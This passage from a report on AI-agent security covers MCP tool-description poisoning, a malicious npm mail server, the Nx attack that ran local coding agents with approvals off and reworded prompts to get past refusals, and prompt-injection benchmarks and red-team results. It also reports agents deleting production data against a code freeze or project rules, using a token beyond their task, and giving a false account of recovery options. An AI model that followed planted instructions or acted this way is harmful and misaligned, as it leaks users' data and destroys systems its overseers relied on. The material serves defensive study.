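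An attacker could also replace a tool's description without changing its code. The model reads the descriptions of all its tools together, so one description can influence how it uses another tool. In a separate CrowdStrike example, the description of a metrics tool contains an instruction to copy an outsider on emailed reports. The model then leaks the reports through a legitimate, unaltered email tool. Scanning the code of either tool would find nothing wrong.

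Both changes are possible because an approval carries over to whatever the server offers next. CrowdStrike recommends signed tool descriptions, pinned versions and explicit approval of every update. An application could, for example, store a hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved description and compare it with a hash of the current one. This would catch a swapped description, but not a change to code on someone else's server that left the description the same.

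CrowdStrike does not demonstrate the attack on a named product, so there is no vendor fix or victim to report. Its examples show how a change could go unnoticed, but not which applications would fail to detect it.

### Searching source code for attack paths

Invariant found the GitHub leak with an automated scanner. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also automates the analysis of an agent's source code. One AI agent, the analyser, reads the code and looks for ways that outside input could reach a sensitive operation, such as changing a file or running a command. A second agent, the exploiter, then attacks a running copy of the target through the interface that an outsider would have. A separate program checks whether the attack worked.

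Liang and colleagues tested AgentXploit on 72 flaws in 12 open-source projects, including AutoGPT, LangChain and OpenClaw. The flaws all came from public reports dated 2023 to 2025, so the test measured how well AgentXploit could rediscover known flaws without being told about them. The attacker's input enters directly in 59 of them, for example through a user's query, and indirectly in the other 13, through something the agent later reads, such as a document or a tool's response. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

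| | Direct (59 flaws) | Indirect (13 flaws) | All (72 flaws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser found the path | 74.6% | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| Exploiter succeeded when given a description of the flaw | 91.5% | 71.8% | 88.0% |
| AgentXploit found and exploited the path | 59.3% | 59.0% | 59.3% |
| Codex did both, with the same token limit | 48.0% | 38.5% | 46.3% |

Finding a path was generally harder than exploiting it. In the run that Liang and colleagues examined in detail, 20 of AgentXploit's 29 failures happened because the analyser missed the path. The figures for indirect paths are rough because they cover only 13 flaws, so each flaw changes the rate by 7.7 percentage points.

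In AutoGPT, the analyser had to notice two checks that worked as written but could still allow a dangerous action. One was in a function that copied code from an address supplied by the model and attached the user's GitHub key to the request. The function checked that the address used a secure connection, but not who owned the server, so if hostile content led the model to supply the address of an attacker's server, the function would send the key there. The other check looked only at the first word of a command before the shell ran the whole line.

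Many of the 72 flaws are conventional programming errors that using a more cautious model would not fix. However, the proportions in this set do not show how common each kind of flaw is in general, because Liang and colleagues kept only flaws they could reproduce and check automatically, and 22 of the 72 came from a single project, GPT_Academic. In its initial run, AgentXploit succeeded on 19 of those 22 flaws but on only 24 of the other 50.

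The language model may also have seen some of these public reports during training. To test for this, Liang and colleagues renamed functions, removed comments and moved files in a sample of 20 cases. The analyser's success rate fell only from 71.7 to 68.3 per cent, so it did not depend much on recognising names or file locations, though it may still have remembered the underlying flaws.

The analyser also raises false alarms. Liang and colleagues checked all five paths it proposed for one project, OpenHands, and rejected two. They intend the system for developers who audit their own code before release, with full access to the source. A typical outside attacker lacks that access unless the project is open source.

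AgentXploit also reported eight flaws outside the test set, five of them in GPT_Academic. Another flaw in the group lets a user-supplied configuration in GPT-Researcher run MCP commands without validation, much as project settings could in Claude Code.

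## Attacks and exposed credentials observed in the field

Attackers have also reached people who never agreed to be tested. The best-documented cases came through npm, the public registry where JavaScript developers get packages. Investigators can usually establish what a malicious package did by reading its code, but finding out whom it harmed is much harder.

### A mail tool with one added line

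CrowdStrike's hypothetical tool, which works normally until people rely on it, had a real counterpart on npm in September 2025. Postmark, which delivers email for other businesses' software, keeps an official MCP server on GitHub that lets agents send mail. Someone copied the code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. A later version added one line that blind-copied every outgoing email to an outside address.

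The security company Koi found the line after its scanning software flagged a change in behaviour in version 1.0.16. Koi counts 15 earlier clean versions and calls the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. Postmark confirmed the impersonation and the backdoor, and said it had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, also dates the change to version 1.0.16.

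The number of victims is far less certain. Koi estimates that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were copied a day, assuming that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. It calls this a guess. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, but this is not a count of users, because an automated build can download the same package many times and some people install a tool without using it. Neither Koi nor Postmark names a victim or counts the stolen messages.

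According to The Hacker News, the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September, so the package was clean for about two days. Koi also warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but that does not match the dates here. Users may have trusted Postmark's name more than the package's record.

The agent called the mail tool with the right recipient and text. The server then added the extra address where neither the model nor a user approving the call would see it, so a more careful model would not have helped. Comparing the tool's description with an approved copy would probably have found nothing, because Koi reports no other change in that version. Staying on an earlier version would have kept the mail private. After Koi got in touch, the developer deleted the package from npm without replying, but the copies already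 on users' machines kept working.

Developers can also get malware from a publisher's official packages. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three malicious versions of an MCP server in the npm namespace of Postman, a different company from Postmark. The entry links to reports on Shai-Hulud, which Santhanalakshmi Ganesan describes as a worm that stole npm and GitHub tokens and republished itself in packages its victims maintained.

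OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a package that took the name of an official MCP server for the Postgres database, without the publisher's prefix. Its install script sent out the computer's host name. A thief might do this to find targets, but so might a researcher testing whether anyone installs the wrong package.

### Nx and the agents already on the machine

Nx is a tool for building software, with about six million installs a week. On the evening of 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx and several related packages. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* gives the maintainers' account.

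An automated job in the project checked the title of each pull request and inserted it into a shell command without sanitizing it, so a command in the title would run. The job also had write access to the repository, which the attacker used to make the publishing job leak the project's npm token. According to the advisory in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx*, the maintainers had already removed the faulty job from the main branch, but they believe the attacker found it on an outdated one. This step involved no language model. As with the compiler at Tymshare, a program applied its own permissions to text from someone who lacked them.

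When a developer installed a malicious version, a script collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens. It then looked for the Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q command-line agents. It started any it found, with approvals switched off, and asked them to list files that might be worth stealing. It put the results in a new public repository on the victim's own GitHub account.

The attacker's program already ran as the user and could give the agent a task directly, so this was not prompt injection. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that using an agent gave the attacker flexibility and a chance of escaping detection, but made the attack less reliable.

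Wiz, a security company, could measure that reliability because the stolen data was public. More than 1,700 users had secrets leaked, and Wiz collected the data for over a thousand of these cases. The agents' part of the search failed at several points:

- Only about half of the victims had any of the three agents installed, and some of those agents had no credit or a faulty login.
- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. The attacker rewrote the request during the attack, and the phrase "penetration testing" led to refusals.
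- Gemini's default limits on which folders it may search stopped almost a quarter of its runs.
- Many of the searches that did run covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that leaked through the agents' searches. More than 2,000 verified secrets leaked in the whole attack, so the ordinary script leaked most of them. These figures reflect the agents people had installed in August 2025, and a more capable agent might search better or refuse more often.

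The maintainers recognised the packages as fake because they lacked provenance, a signed record of where a package was built. Outsiders had also alerted them. npm did not require this record, so developers could install the packages anyway. Strumpflohner writes that the malicious versions were available for four hours. According to the advisory that Fluid Attacks reproduces, that is roughly right for Nx itself, but two smaller packages stayed up until the next morning.

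Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that the Nx extension for a popular code editor installed the malicious versions automatically, so some developers received them without choosing to update. Wiz warned more than 50 large organisations about the theft, and the vast majority said they had not known about it.

These figures leave out some victims, because the script uploaded its results only if the victim had GitHub's command-line tool and a working login. Wiz does not know how many others ran the script and were left with a list of their secrets on disk. The figures are still unusually good, since outsiders would have had very little to count if the attacker had sent everything to a private server.

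### From a stolen token to deleted servers

GitHub took down the repositories of stolen data, but most of the tokens in them still worked. Wiz found almost 90 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens valid on the morning of 28 August, more than a day after the takedown, and almost 80 per cent on the evening of the 29th. By the evening of the 30th, after GitHub had cancelled tokens in bulk, about 5 per cent remained valid.

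According to Safety, attackers used the delay to log in with the stolen tokens and make private repositories public, starting on 28 August. Wiz counts at least 480 affected accounts, two-thirds of them belonging to organisations, and more than 6,700 repositories. Those repositories contained thousands more valid credentials.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes one victim's breach in more detail. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated the breach for a client the report does not name.

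1. An employee opened a code editor that had the Nx extension. The extension updated itself, and the script stole the employee's GitHub token.
2. Later that day, someone used the token to access the client's GitHub account.
3. Two days after the theft, attackers searched the client's automated pipelines for secrets and obtained the credentials of a service account.
4. On the third day, they used the service account to get temporary credentials for the client's Amazon cloud. The pipeline had permission to create new roles there, so they created an administrator.
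5. They copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the client's internal repositories public.

The client noticed the attack three days after the first compromise and removed the attackers' access. Investigators confirmed that the attack caused actual harm. The malware used an agent on the employee's computer to look for files, but the attackers' route into the cloud began with a token that the script took directly. The pipeline's excessive permissions then gave them further access, an instance of what Goel calls privilege amplification. Google Cloud concludes that without the standing permission to create administrators, the attackers would have been much slower or failed.

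The same report describes a theft that began in 2025, when attackers persuaded a developer at a cryptocurrency organisation to download an archive that looked like an open-source project. The developer moved it to a work computer and worked on it in an AI-assisted code editor, and malicious code in the archive ran. The attackers eventually stole several million dollars in cryptocurrency. Google Cloud attributes the theft to a North Korean group with moderate confidence. It does not say whether the AI assistant or the developer started the code, so the case is poor evidence about agents.

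### Skills from a public marketplace

OpenClaw agents can get skills from a marketplace where anyone in the community can offer them. A malicious author can put harmful code in a skill's scripts, as happened with the Nx packages. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) warns that a skill's instructions can also tell the agent to follow a "new process" that serves the attacker.

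Such instructions are difficult to screen for, because a skill's whole purpose is to tell the agent how to do something.

Cisco found that 26 per cent of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability, according to Wang and colleagues. These skills were not necessarily malicious, since a vulnerability can be an honest author's mistake. The percentage also does not show how many people installed the affected skills or whether anyone exploited them.

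### Counting exposed keys

The Nx attackers could steal so much because developers keep long-lived keys where any program they run can read them. MCP servers add more of these keys. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88 per cent required credentials and 53 per cent relied on static API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5 per cent used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access that can expire.

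These percentages describe how the servers expect users to log in, so they do not show that 53 per cent of servers have leaked a key. They also count software projects rather than installations, so a server that nobody uses can count as much as one with thousands of users. Moving to OAuth would limit what a thief can do and for how long, but a stolen token could still be used. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan points out that OAuth and MCP's authorisation scheme issue bearer tokens by default, which work for whoever holds them.

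Searches of public GitHub come closer to measuring actual leaks. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan cites a 2026 survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in 2025. It also found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117, or about 9 per cent, were valid. The number of valid secrets is more useful for judging immediate danger, because cancelled keys no longer work.

The security company GitGuardian detected 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub commits from 2024, and found at least one secret in 4.61 per cent of the 69.6 million repositories it scanned. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) point out that large totals like this depend heavily on what the scanner recognises, what it defines as a secret, how it treats duplicates and how it tests whether a key works. They therefore treat the count as evidence of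 a large supply of exposed credentials, not as a census.

A public scan also misses keys in private repositories, chat histories and files on people's laptops. When it does find a working key, the scan doesn't show whether a thief found it first.

Companies that hold keys for others may not know whether those keys have been copied or used. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored in Spaces, its hosting service for AI applications, and advised those affected to replace them. Kenney and colleagues note that the disclosure does not establish that anyone copied or used every secret. Customers still had to replace their keys because they could not rule it out.

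### Where one key can go

Kenney and colleagues divide the life of an exposed key into five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. Suppose a developer connects a coding agent to a company's ticketing service through an MCP server and pastes the service's API key into the server's configuration file.

1. **Configuration file.** The harness reads the file and passes the key to the server when it starts. The model doesn't need to see the key, but any program that runs as the developer can read it.
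2. **Context.** The connection fails, and the developer asks the agent to find out why. The agent opens the configuration file, and the harness adds its contents to the context. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the key now leaves the laptop with each request.
3. **Logs and other copies.** The harness saves the tool's output in its record of the session. The agent may also put the key in a test script or in its long-term memory, and an error message may carry it to a monitoring service.
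4. **A way out.** The agent commits the test script to a public repository, or follows a planted instruction to print its settings. An honest mistake is enough, such as a developer attaching the session log to a bug report.
5. **Outside service.** Someone finds the key and uses it from another computer. The key's permissions determine whether that person can read one project's tickets or delete everybody's, and access lasts until the key expires or the owner cancels it.

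Deleting the configuration file at the end would leave all the other copies in place, and the owner will cancel the key only after learning that it leaked.

These stages describe what can happen, but real thefts can skip some of them. The Nx script read keys directly from victims' machines, so the keys never had to enter a model's context. Brokers that keep keys from the model would remove the copies in the context and the session log, but they help against a thief on the same computer only if the key is also off the disk or otherwise out of reach.

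The ticketing service may not detect anything unusual. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan observes that services cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person whose credentials it uses. A thief with the same key can look much like either. The Nx attackers published their victims' repositories, but someone who reads tickets without publishing them may never be included in any count of attacks.

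## What benchmarks and red-team competitions measure

Benchmarks can measure how often attacks succeed because researchers set up every attempt and record the outcome. Counts of leaked keys and malicious packages can't provide a success rate because they leave out failed attacks.

### A task, a planted goal and a check

In a typical test, researchers give an agent an ordinary task, such as summarising the user's unread messages. They plant an instruction in one of the messages to do something else, such as forward a private file. When the agent finishes, a program checks whether it forwarded the file.

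AgentDojo, released in 2024, contains 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026). AgentDojo checks the final state of the environment, so an attack does not count as successful if the agent only promises to do what the attacker asked. InjecAgent, also from 2024, combines 17 user tools with 62 attacker goals to produce 1,054 cases. Because these cases reuse the same tools and goals, they contain far fewer than 1,054 separate ideas. In every case, the attacker's instruction arrives in a tool's response.

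AgentDojo also checks whether the agent completed the user's task. Without that check, an agent that refused every task would get a perfect security score. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a filter that blocked slightly more attacks than another method but let the agent finish only 16 per cent of its tasks.

Current models do well on tests like these. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models score so high on the commonly used robustness tests that they have little room left to improve. Help Net Security reports that even against two small models that researchers had trained to resist attacks, standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time, on average.

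These scores partly reflect the kind of task in the test. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers and found that the benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's prompt specifies completely. An agent can complete such tasks even if a defence makes it ignore every instruction in a document. The same defence would make a coding agent useless if it had to follow a project's setup file. The review also found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated search to write the injected text, while tests of defences still relied mainly on hand-written templates.

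### Two public competitions

Red-teamers attack a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run two large public competitions in which people red-teamed agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of the first, held in March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the second.

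| | Published 2025 | Published 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Where the attack came from | The user's own messages or planted text | Planted text only |

In the 2025 competition, entrants eventually made every model break its rules in all the ways they were asked to try. Some entrants acted as dishonest users, such as a patient asking a medical assistant for someone else's records. These direct attacks succeeded in 5.7 per cent of cases on average, compared with 27.1 per cent for attacks that planted text in material the agent read.

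The 27.1 per cent from 2025 is not directly comparable with the much lower rates from the 2026 competition, so the drop is not evidence that agents had become safer. The 2025 rates divide successes by user sessions, while the 2026 rates divide them by single attempts. Dividing the 62,000 successes of 2025 by all 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4 per cent, close to the 3.2 per cent of the later competition.

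The successor also set a harder goal. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5 per cent. Attacks succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini in all of them. They succeeded less often in coding scenarios (2.5 per cent) than in those with other tools (4.8 per cent). Dziemian and colleagues suspect that their coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, looked more like the models' safety training. They found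 no significant link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

The attackers had advantages that a stranger would lack. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack, they knew which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn. But the average rates also include failed attempts by beginners and people trying out ideas, so a skilled attacker may do considerably better.

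The difficulty of a benchmark made from such attacks depends on which model they first worked against. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, the 44 that had worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models. None of those that had worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. A vendor who tests a strong model only with attacks collected from weak ones will make it look more secure than it is.

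Most of these models now have successors. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 2.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is 64.7 per cent, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The choice of model matters a great deal, especially for people who run an open model without a vendor's filters.

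### Injection rates in system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish prompt-injection results in their system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of new models. The figures for Claude below come from reports by The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*) and VentureBeat. Those for OpenAI's models come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

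| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks: 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| | 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| | 100 attempts | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding: 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| | Operating a screen: 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Planted text, average | 3.77% |
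| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test: 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| | Browser: 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Planted text, average | 2.87% |

Attack success rates for Opus 4.6 range from 0 to 78.6 per cent depending on the test, so someone could quote one figure to praise the model or another to criticise it. The zero comes from a narrowly limited coding environment. The highest rate comes from persistent attacks on the model while it used a graphical interface with extended thinking on. Anthropic's additional safeguards stopped only some of those attacks.

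The 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 is a real improvement on the 5.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, because both models faced the same test with 15 attempts. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Sol is an average from the company's own tests, so it can't be compared with the Opus 5 figure to judge which model is safer.

OpenAI's failure rates for direct attacks, which arrive through the chat, are much lower, at about 0.05 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.01 per cent for GPT-6 Sol. The rates for planted text are more relevant to people who use agents, because a stranger's bug report reaches the agent as a file or a tool's response.

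### One attempt and a hundred

Suppose an attack has probability p of succeeding at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 2 per cent, the chance of at least one success is about 18 per cent over 10 attempts and 87 per cent over 100. A low success rate per attempt therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Here k is the number of attacks, not the number of documents an agent reads, most of which are not malicious.

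Real attempts are rarely independent. Attacks on Opus 4.5 had a 4.7 per cent success rate with one attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38 per cent in 10 attempts and 99 per cent in 100, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent.

Scenarios that differ in difficulty produce this kind of gap. Suppose attackers can never succeed in half of the scenarios and have a 4 per cent chance per attempt in the rest. The average is still 2 per cent, but after 100 attempts at each scenario they will have succeeded in about 49 per cent of scenarios, not the 87 per cent expected if every scenario had a 2 per cent chance. More attempts don't help in the half where attacks never succeed, so a developer needs to know which scenarios those are, and the average doesn't show this.

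Attempts can also be near-copies of one another. In the 2026 competition, one entrant contributed 63 almost identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which one automated tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282, but both had mostly reworded a few tricks. The researchers retrained the model on each collection separately and tried new attacks on the two retrained models. The larger collection gave weaker protection, with 19 of 40 tasks hijacked in the worst case, compared with 11 for the smaller collection. Forty tasks is a small sample, though the larger collection also did worse in two of the three other setups.

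The same attack can succeed or fail by chance. Dziemian and colleagues tried each attack once per model during the competition. When they later reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. An attack that failed once might likewise have worked on a second try.

By the same formula, an attack that works 2.3 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing in all 129 independent attempts. The lack of successful attacks in Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to roughly 2 per cent, even if the scenarios were independent and represented real attacks well.

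An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because p rises from one attempt to the next.

### Attackers who study the defence

Many tests of defences reuse a fixed list of attacks from earlier papers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of a model. Its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. For two of the defences, the success rate was as low as 1 per cent with AgentDojo's own attacks but more than 95 per cent with the adaptive attack.

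In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed text, scored the model's response and kept what looked promising. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 people, who beat the defences in every scenario they attacked. The fixed attacks succeeded in none of those scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They defend this choice by pointing to cryptography, where a system has to withstand an attacker who knows its design. A success rate above 90 per cent therefore shows that a determined attacker can get through, but it doesn't predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. A vendor could reasonably argue that a defence is still worthwhile if it makes attackers use more resources, but a test with a fixed list of attacks doesn't measure that either.

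*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) later reached a similar result with a different setup. It tested defences against a program built to revise its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The program tried to extract secrets from a model's answers, so the experiment provides less evidence about harmful tool calls.

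Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code's auto mode against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for the product that succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of tries. Both results can be correct, because the firm measured an average over the attacks on its list, while Rehberger measured a single attack he had built to work.

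Anthropic also tests its models against adaptive attackers and runs a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for attacks that work. Scores from adaptive tests depend on the attacker's skill and persistence, so two scores are comparable only if the attackers had similar skill, knowledge and time. For instance, the security company PromptArmor claims that its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, although Gray Swan's tracker lists a rate of 2.5 per cent for that model.

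### Tests without an attacker

A model could resist every attack in these suites and still wipe a live database because the test settings pointed at it. Kumar and colleagues criticise InjecAgent for this gap, since every case in it involves an attacker. They recommend tests that vary the agent's workload, permissions and surroundings without adding hostile text.

Newer suites often have the same gap. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents on software projects and covers harms such as deleting protected data, but the danger always comes from a harmful request or from material an adversary has planted. The suite also includes harmless versions of its tasks to check that an agent can do the work.

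Other researchers have started to test for harm that agents cause during harmless tasks. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to change one user's login settings on a server but changes the policy for everyone. Its own tasks also begin with a harmless request, but some lead the agent to phishing sites or scam emails. A benchmark described as using "benign instructions" may therefore still include an attacker.

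Results also depend on how a study defines harm. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) repeatedly reworded harmless instructions until an agent did something dangerous. It excluded general mistakes and counted only behaviour in which the agent worked towards a harmful outcome, so the agent that deleted a home directory because of a file named `~` would probably not have counted. Rewording instructions this way finds failures that nobody had thought of, but a deliberate search cannot show how often they happen in normal use.

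*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) keeps each coding task's original test of whether the code works and adds a second test that detects a particular harm. It counts the runs in which the agent both completes the task and causes the harm. Users are especially likely to miss such harm because the code they asked for works.

An agent with a high rate of harm may just be bad at every task. *SEAM* (2026) checks for this by pairing each task with a harmless version. The hazards are everyday ones, such as allergies and drug interactions, and the agent can notice them only by combining two facts that are harmless separately. A third version of each task adds one sentence that states the hazard. If an agent avoids the harm only in that version, it could do the task safely but failed to combine the facts. The tasks run in two applications built for the benchmark, so they are tidier than real work.

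Researchers made up or searched for all of these hazards. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) instead took its hazards from reported incidents. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of runs, compared with at most 1 per cent in matched controls.

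## Case reports of damage with no attacker

Owners and suppliers have published detailed accounts of agents that destroyed real data during ordinary work. Four of these accounts, none involving an attacker, describe how the damage happened clearly enough to follow.

A single case can prove that a sequence of events is possible with the permissions and settings in place at the time, but not how often it happens or whether another model would have chosen differently. Owners tend to write within days of the loss, and suppliers want to reassure their customers, so the most reliable facts are those that both sides agree on or that one side admits against its own interest.

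### A code freeze on Replit

Replit has an agent that writes and runs apps from users' descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin used it to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people who run software companies. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live production database after nine days and more than 100 hours of work. The database contained records of 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

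Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and repeated it in eleven all-caps warnings. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. The empty results may well have prompted the deletion, but describing the agent as panicked is an interpretation.

The agent could reach live data because the app used the same database for development and customers, which SaaStr admits it had never imagined. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's design offered no way to enforce one.

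Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, a rollback does cover database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal what it had done, but also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. That lack of access is a simpler explanation for the false answer.

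Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible". He offered a refund and promised a postmortem, according to NDTV. NDTV also reports that the agent deleted a "code base", but Masad and SaaStr both describe a database.

Replit then began to give apps separate development and production databases, and by default the agent can reach only the development one. It also announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr doubts that this mode is a real freeze. Separate databases would have protected the records even if the agent ignored the freeze. Wang and colleagues later tested this by rebuilding the case with and without the shared database.

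### An old state file at DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club runs online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a state file, and its destroy command removes whatever that file lists. Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* describes what happened on the night of 26 February 2026:

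1. Grigorev wanted to move a new website to AWS, Amazon's cloud. He added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two apart.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform found no record of any infrastructure and started to build all of it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.
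3. He asked Claude to find and delete only the duplicates, using AWS's own command-line tool. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and told Claude where to find it, for comparison.
4. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. Claude said it could not finish the job with AWS's tool and would run `terraform destroy`, which it called cleaner and simpler. Grigorev let it.

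The command removed the database, the network and the servers. If it had run with the state file from step 2, it would have deleted the duplicates, as Grigorev expected. He agreed to a sensible command without knowing that its target had changed. Terraform can list what it is about to delete, but he had left the agent to plan and run commands, and he mentions automatic approval in his timeline.

Fortune (2026) says the root cause was a setup mistake on the new laptop, which confused the automation about what was safe to delete. That account omits the restoration of the state file. The missing file made Terraform create duplicates, and the live platform was at risk only once the file was restored.

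AWS took a snapshot of the database every night, but the snapshots disappeared along with the database. AWS told Grigorev that the deletion request had covered them too. Its support staff then found a copy that he could not see in his console, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The table of students' answers alone had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev had never tested a full restore. He now runs one every night, keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and runs every Terraform command himself.

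### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's infrastructure supplier, Railway. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. One call deleted the production data and the backups in nine seconds. Rules in Cursor and in PocketOS's own project prohibited the agent from taking destructive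 steps unasked.

On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway answered with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

| | Crane, the day after | Railway, the following week |
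|---|---|---|
| **Deletion** | The call ran at once, with no confirmation | The same; only the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo it |
| **Token** | Every Railway token has full access | Narrower tokens existed, but the choice was not obvious |
| **Backups** | They were in the same volume and went with it | They looked unavailable in the dashboard; an offsite copy survived |
| **Outcome** | Three months of data missing | All data recovered |

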